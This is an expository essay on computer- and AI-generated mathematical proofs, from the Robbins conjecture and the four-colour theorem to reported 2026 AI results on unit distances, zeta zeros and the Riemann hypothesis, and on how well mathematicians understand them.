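The researchers proved that this procedure agrees with the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from a reversal of the path. They believe this is the first time anyone has extracted a new description of a well-studied map of this kind from a trained network.

The discovery is real but small, because the map was already known and the procedure amounts to sorting the steps by height. An older construction called the sweep map also sorts steps by level, although Huang and colleagues mention it as a description of the inverse map. People also supplied the exact rule; the network followed only a "fuzzy" version of it. A probe could recover the heights from the network's internal numbers with 84% accuracy.

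*PatternMiner* tried to automate this kind of work on five open-ended problems in algebra. Its language-model agents often read known facts out of the small networks they trained, such as a condition under which certain coefficients must be zero. Other patterns were too messy to state as conjectures. The system proved new theorems, but mainly through computed examples, counterexamples and algebra. In one comparison, features from a popular interpretability tool were no more useful for prediction than random combinations of the network's internal numbers.

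In one experiment, seeing inside a network did help an agent find a better rule. Two agents saw the same predictions from a network trained on a problem about permutations, and each had to write a rule for making the right choice. One of them also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers swapped parts of the network's internal activity between examples. Its rule worked on 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's. The better rule still failed on 35 pairs, so it was not yet a statement anyone could prove.

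## What became of proofs by earlier theorem provers and exhaustive search?

Computers have helped to prove theorems since the 1970s, so mathematicians have had decades to study some of the results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes two older kinds of computer proof. In one, a program combines formulas until it reaches the one it needs. In the other, it checks a huge but finite number of cases. According to the paper, the computer contributed only speed, and a person with enough time could have done the same. Mathematicians have since rewritten some of these proofs for human readers and replaced another with a quite different argument, but a few are no clearer than when they appeared.

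### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of it. With + for "or" and n for "not", the first two are x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterwards that a simpler equation could take its place:

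n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This equation holds in ordinary logic. "Neither x nor y" and "y but not x" together cover exactly the cases where x is false, and negating that gives x. The hard part was to show that Huntington's equation follows from it. This would be easy if two negations cancelled, so that n(n(x)) = x. In Robbins's equation, the negation of n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) is x, so negating both sides would give n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x). Replacing x with n(x) throughout, and then n(n(x)) with x, would give Huntington's equation. But nobody could show that two negations cancel. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) adds that the only known algebras satisfying Robbins's equations were Boolean, which gave people little to base an intuition on.

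Around 1980 S. Winker found that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that the algebra contains two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, describes how the program EQP, developed at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that such elements exist. EQP assumed that they don't and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction. It treated x + y and y + x as the same expression, which avoids a lot of repetition but lets two formulas match in an enormous number of ways. A rule of thumb kept only the simplest matches, in some cases tens instead of millions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, there were fourteen searches of several days each. The successful one ran for about eight days and ended on 10 October 1996. That search relied on Winker's reduction and did not prove the original statement directly.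 *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) finds the same pattern in several later cases, where a person first reduces the problem to something a machine can attack.

The proof had only 17 steps, later cut to eight, but it was hard to follow because some steps substitute complicated expressions for no apparent reason. Bernd Dahn reworked it by hand in 1998. In *The Robbins problem*, Kauffman (2001) changed the notation and argued that this makes the proof accessible to people. Grabowski (2001) used Dahn's version to write a formal proof in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*. In *Robbins Algebra*, Veroff (2002) gave a single derivation of Huntington's equation without going through Winker's condition.

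It is less clear that anyone learned why the conjecture is true. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, adapted from one by McCune, reports that mathematicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained "little insight into the nature of the problem". All proofs known by 2000 were based on EQP's. Kauffman's claim is compatible with this, since a person can follow every step of a derivation without seeing why anyone would have expected it.

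### Ugly proofs in loop theory

Mathematicians have learned more from the same kind of program in loop theory. A loop is a set with a multiplication in which one element acts as 1 and division always works, but (xy)z need not equal x(yz). Without associativity, calculations quickly become long and unfamiliar, but many of the theorems are equations that a program can search for.

In 1956 Bruck and Paige studied a class of loops and evidently suspected that they all satisfy the Moufang identities, such as x((yz)x) = (xy)(zx), which partly make up for the missing associative law. Another mathematician proved this for the commutative case, but the general question was largely forgotten. Kinyon (2011), in *Ken Kunen*, recalls sending the question in 1999 to the set theorist Kenneth Kunen, who gave it to Otter, a program related to EQP. Four or five days later Kunen sent him an email with the subject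 line "An ugly proof".

Kinyon and Kunen tried to translate the proof from the beginning, which Kinyon calls a mistake. Their colleague J. D. Phillips started at the end and worked backwards until he reached facts that Bruck and Paige had already proved. Most of the published version has a clear motivation, but it centres on a calculation that Kinyon doubts people could have discovered, although they can easily check it. This is some evidence that these programs contributed more than speed.

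Kinyon credits Kunen with the principle that people who use such programs should turn the proofs into human ones whenever that is reasonable. Doing so helped Kunen and Joan Hart in their search for single equations from which all the laws of certain groups follow. By studying Otter's output, they found conceptual proofs that led them to more such equations. In later work on loops, Otter proved enough separate instances of a theorem for Kinyon, Kunen and Phillips to construct an induction covering all of them. Both cases meet Thurston's standard better than the Robbins proof does, because people took an idea from the machine's work and developed it further.

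Programs can also help with the simplifying. Veroff developed a technique in which the steps of one proof serve as hints for the next search, so that the program gives priority to formulas resembling them. Kinyon has used hints to simplify proofs, by running the program again under tighter limits until long formulas drop out. Someone still has to find the idea in what remains. Arthan and Oliva (2019), in *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4*, give a small example that uses Otter's successor, Prover9. They write x ∪ y for an operation that combines two elements, and x ≥ y when x ∪ y = x. Prover9 needs 20 steps to show that x ≥ y and y ≥ z imply x ≥ z. A person can write

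x ∪ z = (x ∪ y) ∪ z = x ∪ (y ∪ z) = x ∪ y = x.

In their research on algebras connected with many-valued logic, Arthan and Oliva drew new abstractions and conjectures from machine proofs and gave these back to the program. They admit that extracting a readable proof is not always easy.

### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose terms are all 1 or −1, one can pick a step d and add up the terms x_d, x_2d, x_3d and so on, stopping at any point. The largest distance from zero that any of these sums reaches is called the discrepancy of the sequence. Paul Erdős conjectured that no such sequence has a finite discrepancy.

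A few lines are enough to rule out a discrepancy of 1. Every sum would have to be zero after an even number of terms. Suppose x₁ = 1. Then x₂ = −1, and with steps of 2, x₄ = 1. Since the third and fourth terms must cancel, x₃ = −1, and so x₆ = 1. In the same way, x₅ = −1, x₁₀ = 1 and x₉ = −1. With steps of 6, x₁₂ = −1. But with steps of 3, x₉ and x₁₂ would have to cancel, and both are −1. Starting from x₁ = −1 only reverses all the signs, so no such sequence has 12 terms.

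In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa settled the next case, discrepancy 2. They expressed it as a question about true-or-false variables and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms and proved that one of 1,161 is impossible. The proof filled about 13 gigabytes, later reduced to 850 megabytes. It left discrepancy 3 open.

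A year later Tao proved the conjecture for every bound, using different ideas. One of them concerns multiplicative sequences, in which x_mn equals x_m times x_n. In such a sequence the sums for step d are the running totals multiplied by x_d, which is 1 or −1, so they have the same size for every step. In one example, the nth term depends on the number left after dividing all factors of 3 out of n. The term is 1 if that number leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and −1 if it leaves 2. The total of the first n terms is then the number of 1s when n is written in base 3. It reaches 4 at n = 40, which is 1111 in base 3, and it grows without limit, though very slowly.

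A Polymath project had already reduced the conjecture to a statement about random multiplicative sequences whose terms can be any complex numbers of size 1. Tao showed that if the totals stayed small, nearby terms would have to be correlated. Only sequences closely resembling the example can have such correlations, and their totals grow anyway. Number theorists have since used Tao's theorem about correlations on other problems.

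Tao's proof implies that sequences of discrepancy 2 must end somewhere, but only the computer proof gives the exact length, 1,161, at which they become impossible. Tao's proof replaced the computer proof as an answer to Erdős's question, but it didn't make the computer proof any more readable.

### Why 7,825?

A Pythagorean triple consists of whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. They split the problem into about a million parts and had a SAT solver rule out each one. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes. Yu and Jia note that checking it still takes about two days on a computing cluster, and that reading random samples would provide almost no assurance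 that it is correct.

A much smaller problem shows how such a proof works. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards red or blue so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So two colours work only up to 4. With five colours the limit is 160, and Heule's proof of this, announced in 2017, takes up two petabytes.

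We can still explain how any particular colouring fails by looking at 7,825. Its square is both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800². If the first pair is red and the second is blue, no colour is left for 7,825. It is the largest member of seven triples, and the theorem implies that in every valid colouring up to 7,824, at least one of these triples has two red smaller members and another has two blue ones.

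But nothing about 7,825 itself suggests that it should be the limit. The smaller number 5,525 is the largest member of 22 triples and causes no such problem. The limit depends on how thousands of triples constrain one another, and its exact value may have no short explanation. The search also doesn't show why a limit exists at all. For sums, Issai Schur gave a short proof in 1916 that a limit exists for any number of colours, so mathematicians understood the general fact long before anyone computed 160. For triples, the computation itself established that two colours are not enough, but it doesn't settle the question for three.

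### Fifty years of the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have worked longest on the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof changed what counts as a proof. Its method goes back to a failed attempt by Alfred Kempe in 1879, retold in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Suppose some maps need more than four colours. A formula of Euler's implies that the smallest such map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country is left blank, the rest can be coloured with four colours, because the map was the smallest exception. The blank country can then be coloured too, unless its neighbours use all four colours.

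Suppose an uncoloured country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order. The red neighbour belongs to a connected group of red and green countries. If that group does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green within it makes red available for the uncoloured country. If it does, the group separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, and swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side makes blue available. With five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood discovered that they can interfere with each other.

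Later proofs use a long list of larger arrangements, called configurations, instead of the country with five neighbours. Each configuration must be reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a smallest exception. The list must also be unavoidable, meaning every map contains at least one configuration from it. To show that the list is unavoidable, mathematicians assign each country 6 minus its number of neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, these numbers add up to 12. Fixed rules then move amounts between nearby countries, and a configuration from the list must appear wherever a positive amount remains.

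Appel and Haken's list had 1,482 configurations. In *A new proof of the four-colour theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) announced a simpler proof that needed only 633. *Accepted proofs* (2023) reports that the new proof also cut the procedure from 487 steps to 32, so that a strong specialist could check it in a day or two. Georges Gonthier later turned this version into a formal proof. But Thomas, one of the four people who simplified the proof, describes the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

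The list of configurations has grown since then. John Steinberger used 2,822 so that he could rely on only the simplest kind of reducibility. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 to prove a stronger theorem. The older proofs guarantee one reducible configuration in a map, so a program that colours maps has to find it, shrink the map a little and start again, which takes about n² steps for n countries. The new proof guarantees that the number of separate places where the map can be reduced grows in proportion to its size, which cuts the time to about n log n.

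The researchers built their list of configurations by running the code repeatedly and adding one wherever the output showed a gap. No person needs to look at the configurations, and Inoue and colleagues argue that people can follow the code for a case analysis more easily than a long analysis done by hand. To find so many configurations, the team also searched "flat" regions, where every country has six neighbours. Such regions also occur on a torus, and the team is now trying to prove colouring theorems for other surfaces. This proof has far more cases than its predecessors, but it shows more understanding if the standard is what else people can do with it.

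Every accepted proof of the Four Colour Theorem uses a computer. In *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Feghali (2024) announced a 13-page pen-and-paper argument, but in October 2026 Inoue and colleagues still wrote that all correct proofs use computers. Carsten Thomassen, one of those colleagues, told Quanta Magazine that he still wanted a proof that doesn't use a computer.

### Length, cases and the kind of statement

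A proof's length affects whether anyone can read it, but doesn't explain which proofs people come to understand. The Robbins proof still gave little insight after it was shortened to eight steps. Wolfram's *Who Can Understand the Proof?* describes another machine proof, which shows that all of Boolean algebra follows from a single equation. Wolfram was still challenging readers to understand it twenty-five years after its discovery.

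A proof's reliance on cases seems a better guide to whether people can come to understand it, because thousands of separate checks leave no single line of argument to retell. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) suggests that the Robbins problem suited a machine for a similar reason, since the machine could search for the proof as a single object in a vast space of possible sequences of formulas. But calculation is sometimes only a first stage. Mathematicians originally used computers to prove that several of the sporadic groups, exceptional objects in the theory of symmetry, exist, but in most cases they later found shorter proofs that didn't need a computer.

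The kind of statement probably matters most. The numbers 1,161, 7,825 and 160 are exact limits, and each is still known only from a search, whereas people have proved the general statements, Erdős's conjecture and Schur's theorem. The four-colour theorem also concerns an exact limit, which may be why it has no known general explanation even though it covers infinitely many maps. If five colours are allowed, a single swap of Kempe's kind is enough and the proof fits on a page, but a single swap is not enough with four.

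These are only a few cases, and people have put unequal effort into them. Strong mathematicians tried for decades to prove Erdős's conjecture, but far fewer people have a reason to spend years on why a colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

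## What have mathematicians learned from the AI proofs of open problems in 2026?

Many of the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 had interested mathematicians for decades. The systems usually wrote their arguments in prose, so specialists could at least try to read them. Within weeks, mathematicians rewrote two of these proofs in simpler form. Another proof ran to 166 pages, and shortly after its release nobody was known to have read all of it.

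### Unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found sets with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens for every construction. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The model was not built specifically for mathematics, and the company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

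The new construction generalizes the old one. We can write a grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. These numbers, called Gaussian integers, factor into primes much as whole numbers do. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both lie at distance √65 from the origin, because 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65. With their reflections and quarter turns, they give a grid point 16 neighbours at this distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Each further prime that factors like 5 and 13 doubles the number of neighbours, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid must be larger.

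The Gaussian integers have degree 2, because each one is built from two whole numbers. Numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3 have degree 4, and other number systems have much higher degrees. In a suitable system of degree D, a prime splits into D factors that form D/2 pairs, so it offers D/2 choices between two factors instead of one choice. Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect. With t primes of size about T, each point has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours, and the set has about n = T^(Dt/2) points. The number of neighbours is therefore

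2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2 / log T).

Erdős kept D at 2 and added more and more primes. The primes had to get larger, so T grew and the exponent log 2/log T shrank to zero. The AI construction keeps the primes fixed and lets D grow, so the exponent stays the same. Its points form a grid in D-dimensional space, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives the planar set.

This estimate does not account for two problems. Numbers in these systems may factor in more than one way, so not every choice of factors gives a usable point, and the high-dimensional grid may be too sparse. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that there are infinite sequences of number systems in which both problems remain limited.

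### What people did with the unit distance proof

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It gives a complete proof in a few pages, followed by a personal comment from each of the nine. Daniel Litt says it didn't take long to become convinced that the original proof was correct. Victor Wang thinks checking went smoothly because the argument is short and needs only the algebraic number theory taught in a first or second graduate course.

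The companion proof is simpler than the model's, which used many primes and needed a delicate argument to control how they all split. After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if one uses high powers of its factors. With the prime 101, the nine mathematicians get an exponent about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014 the same month, and by early July the record was about 1.036.

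Others changed the construction or used it elsewhere. With help from Anthropic's model Mythos, people found a version in which the degree and the number of primes grow together. It gives a weaker bound but needs less number theory. Tao remarks that this version could easily have come first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's construction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote a one-page argument that refutes Erdős's original bound by elementary means, and Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a formal proof of it. Cosmin Pohoata calls adding primes "horizontal amplification" and raising the degree "vertical amplification". Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues soon used vertical amplification to build a counterexample to the conjecture that a finite set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*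 (Bloom, 2026) explains this counterexample together with the one for unit distances.

Specialists can also say where the method stops working. In the companion paper, Sawin tries it on two related problems, one about the number of different distances among n points and the other about unit distances in three dimensions. In both, each prime contributes far too little to offset the losses. Someone who had only checked the proof would find this hard to predict, so it is good evidence that specialists understand the method.

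### Why nobody had found it

Although the proof was easy to absorb, Bloom explains that finding it earlier would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help and know the relevant theory. Sawin adds that anyone who replaced the Gaussian integers with another fixed system and let the number of primes grow would have got Erdős's bound back, whichever system they chose. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems with ever higher degree. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general kind and had thought of raising the degree, but found the idea "very scary" because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

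Timothy Gowers proposes measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the first two hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalize the known construction. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about different distances, which brought unexpected tools into the field. Gowers would still have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

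The hints are short partly because the pieces already existed. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the AI paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. She also believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a particular reason to. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

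A second AI system later reached the same central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds, it had written a 22-page draft using the same kind of number systems. By then its developers knew that a counterexample existed. Both models had learned from human mathematics, so this agreement, which convergent realism would predict, shows only that two systems found the same way of combining known ideas.

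Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught people something about geometry. They now know that deep number theory matters for such problems in geometry, but they did not get the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

### Two thirds of the zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of a complex variable, control how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of them, apart from the well-understood trivial zeros, lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Before the hypothesis was proved in November, mathematicians measured progress partly by the share of zeros they could prove were on the line. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that this share is positive, Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that it is at least a third, and later work raised the record to 41.6%. In August,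 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, present Claude's argument, which they checked and condensed. It starts from Hugh Montgomery's 1973 theorem that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning not double or higher. Montgomery's method adds up a weight over all pairs of zeros. For zeros on the critical line the weight is never negative, so one can drop most of the pairs and keep only those in which the two zeros coincide. If some zeros lie off the line, the weight can be negative and this step fails. Other mathematicians had shown that the total is still about 4/3 times the number of zeros without the hypothesis, but they could not draw Montgomery's conclusion from it.

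Claude's argument keeps every pair. It puts all the zeros into one large symmetric table of numbers and studies the table's eigenvalues. In the simplified case where different zeros do not interfere with one another, a simple zero on the line gives the eigenvalue 1, and a double zero on the line gives 2. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Each pair gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue, which add up to 2, so the positive one is greater than 2.

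Now add up the squares of the eigenvalues. The total is Montgomery's 4N/3, where N is the number of zeros, counting a double zero twice. Each simple zero on the line contributes 1. The others contribute at least 4 for every two zeros, or at least 2 each. If there are s simple zeros on the line, then

s + 2(N − s) ≤ 4N/3,

so s ≥ 2N/3. The real proof needs an inequality for tables in which the zeros do interfere, and a better choice of weight raises the bound from 66.7% to 67.25%.

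Claude found this result while attempting the Riemann hypothesis itself, at the request of Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician. One of about sixty subsidiary agents tried to bound the number of negative eigenvalues, found that its method gave no information about them, and counted the positive ones instead. This seemed to show that half the zeros lie on the critical line. Claude at first thought the argument was probably wrong and gave it to three separate reviewing agents, who found no error. Another agent then found the inequality that raised the share to two thirds.

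Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, both experts on zeta zeros, read the paper, which comes with a Lean proof. James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that the result seemed to provide one (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*).

### Simpler proofs of the same bound

A month after the announcement, Lamzouri (2026) published a conceptually simpler argument in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. Lamzouri describes Claude's version as intricate, with a main mechanism that is "not immediately transparent". The new proof replaces the large table with a single inequality about functions, to which Lamzouri can apply the known total for pairs of zeros directly. It also gives two estimates that are not in Claude's paper, one of which is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. Lamzouri both simplified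 the argument and got more out of it, which is strong evidence of understanding by the criteria used so far.

In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) derived the bound from two older papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Bombieri, Murty and Zaharescu were all at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 2000, when Bombieri was lecturing on the subject and the other two were finishing their paper. According to Ye, people could have combined the two papers then and had the result 26 years before Claude did.

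Two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ somewhat on how much of the idea already existed. Ye credits Bombieri with discovering the mechanism that deals with zeros off the line. Alpöge and Furman say that Bombieri had used the negative eigenvalues to count such zeros, but they know of no earlier work that combined the positive eigenvalues with Montgomery's total. On either account, the new step combined existing ideas, and number theorists could recognize it once they had seen it.

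Other people began to improve the bound almost at once. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites a public repository dated 11 August, the day after the announcement, with a bound of 67.319%. By October the bound was 67.35%. These gains are tiny because, as Alpöge and Furman explain, no argument that uses only this kind of information about pairs of zeros can give a bound above about 68.2%.

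The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made the number in the August result obsolete. All the nontrivial zeros lie on the line, and by an earlier theorem that assumed the hypothesis, at least 70.37% of them are simple. Only the method of the August result still matters, and it is useful that people had understood it by the time the hypothesis was proved.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with internal friction moves. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems was to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that the speed can become infinite. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd writes in his essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consists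 of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. In the machine's summary, a vortex "spirals inward and gets increasingly elongated" until the velocity is infinite.

When Gamburd wrote, soon after the release, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole text. The formal proof establishes that the theorem is true, but it remained unclear how well anyone understood the argument.

People do understand closely related work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building, by hand, singular solutions to the simpler equations for a frictionless fluid. Their method repeats one gluing step infinitely many times. In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster took this programme much further with the help of AI and a Lean repository. Tao recalls that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call, which meets Thurston's standard for communication between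 experts.

The telephone call was about the proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster, so it doesn't show that anyone understands OpenAI's. Gamburd writes that the machine assembled its strategy from a human programme. If so, specialists already know what the pieces are for and can look for the point where the machine's argument goes beyond that programme. A proof built from a known programme should be easier to absorb than an equally long one that starts from nothing, so the human contribution matters for understanding the proof as well as for credit.

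Gamburd treats the proof as a turning point at which understanding stops being part of mathematics, but the essay's own description supports a weaker conclusion. Gamburd expects that people can still read the 166 pages and uses the word "unreadable" only for proofs that do not exist yet. Andrew Wiles's main paper on Fermat's Last Theorem is also more than a hundred pages long, and nobody expected mathematicians to absorb it in a week. The Lean code, however, is nearly a third of the size of Mathlib, and nobody would read it from beginning to end.

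### Unique games

OpenAI's October release was larger still. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables, all with the same list of possible values, and rules that each link two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other.

Take variables x, y and z with possible values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules

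y = x + 1,  z = y + 1,  x = z + 2,

keeping only remainders after division by 3. Starting from x and going round once adds 4, which is the same as adding 1, so we never get back to the value we started with. At most two of the three rules can hold together. When all the rules of a game can hold, it is easy to find values that work. One tries each value for one variable and follows the rules to the others.

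The conjecture is that, if the list of values is long enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which all or nearly all the rules can hold together from games in which hardly any can. This means that an efficient method for distinguishing them would also solve a huge range of other problems for which no efficient method is known.

Theorists had used the conjecture for years without a proof. For example, suppose we want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of such links. Khot and three colleagues showed that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

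The proof comes with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson's October blog post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the construction in the proof completely new. Bubeck had said almost the opposite about unit distances. Moshkovitz had presumably followed the construction far enough to compare it with known ones, so at least one specialist had made some progress in understanding the proof. But this is one person's early reaction, and a specialist can recognize that an idea is new before being able to explain why it works.

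The unit distance proof and the result on zeta zeros combined ideas that specialists already had, so they could recognize the parts quickly. The unique games construction is more novel, which makes it a better test of whether people and machines can share concepts. If other theorists learn it, simplify it and use it on other problems, they will have gained a concept from a machine. That would support convergent realism more strongly than a new combination of old ideas does.

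### Too few readers or ideas that are too hard?

The two results that people understood quickly had short arguments that used familiar mathematics, and the companies had arranged for experts to read them. Because both results had all three advantages, it is hard to say which one mattered most.

How well people understand a proof depends partly on how many experts are available to read it. Nine mathematicians worked on the unit distance proof. Giving each of the 722 October papers the same attention would take about 6,500 expert readings, many of them in fields with only a few specialists. Litt says algebraic and arithmetic geometry have so few people that attention limits progress on practically every problem. Wang suspects that even the unit distance proof would have been harder to check if it had been somewhat longer, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.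 A month after the October proof of combinatorial invariance, specialists had mentioned it but not explained it, which is consistent with a shortage of readers.

Nobody had reported reading the Navier–Stokes proof, and its length and the short time since its release are probably enough to explain why. Lack of interest cannot explain it, because the problem carries a million-dollar prize and twenty-five Fields Medalists published a declaration within a week of the announcement. There is no report of a specialist who studied the proof for months and still could not say what made it work.

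Lamzouri found the mechanism of Claude's proof difficult to see, even though the paper was short and two mathematicians had written it up. The difficulty came as much from the presentation as from the idea, and a clearer route was found within a month.

Another possibility, which Gowers raised in August in remarks reproduced in *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), is that there may be less to understand. The most notable AI results up to then had mostly been examples and counterexamples, and a counterexample can settle a question without a new general theory. The Navier–Stokes solution with infinite speed also fits this pattern, as does OpenAI's November disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis do not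 fit it, and are closer to a harder test that Gowers, as Gamburd quotes him, had proposed: theorems whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

Peter Sarnak has suggested a stricter test, which Gamburd also describes. A machine would start with no human theory and try to settle a conjecture of Ramanujan's that people proved with a large body of abstract theory. Sarnak expects the machine to fail. None of the 2026 results comes close to these conditions. Claude, for example, downloaded 54 papers while working on the zeros. It is not very surprising that people can follow arguments assembled from their own literature. So far, the proofs people have not absorbed mostly lack readers and time. The unique games proof is the most likely to show whether the ideas themselves are an obstacle.

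## How much of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis do people understand?

Specialists could read the AI proofs about unit distances and zeta zeros soon after their release, because both came as papers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, but it came as computer code. Independent checks confirmed it within about a day. Two weeks after the release, people can explain the overall strategy and the last step, which leads from a bound on primes to the zeros of the zeta function. The bound is much harder, and a written proof of it fills most of a 700-page manuscript.

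### A wave for every zero

The zeta function begins as a sum over all whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

For s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, a website built by the model Claude Fable 5.2, shows how Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

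The factor for 2 covers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 covers 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying all the factors produces every whole number exactly once, because each has only one factorization into primes. This is why the function carries information about the primes. The sum is finite only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s, where it has zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros have real part 1/2, except the trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

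Each zero adds a wave to the error in the standard estimates for primes. If the zero has real part β, its wave grows like y^β as y, the number counted up to, increases. Zeros off the critical line would come in mirror-image pairs, and one zero of each pair would have a real part above 1/2, so its wave would grow faster than the wave of a zero on the line. That is why Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over the count of primes.

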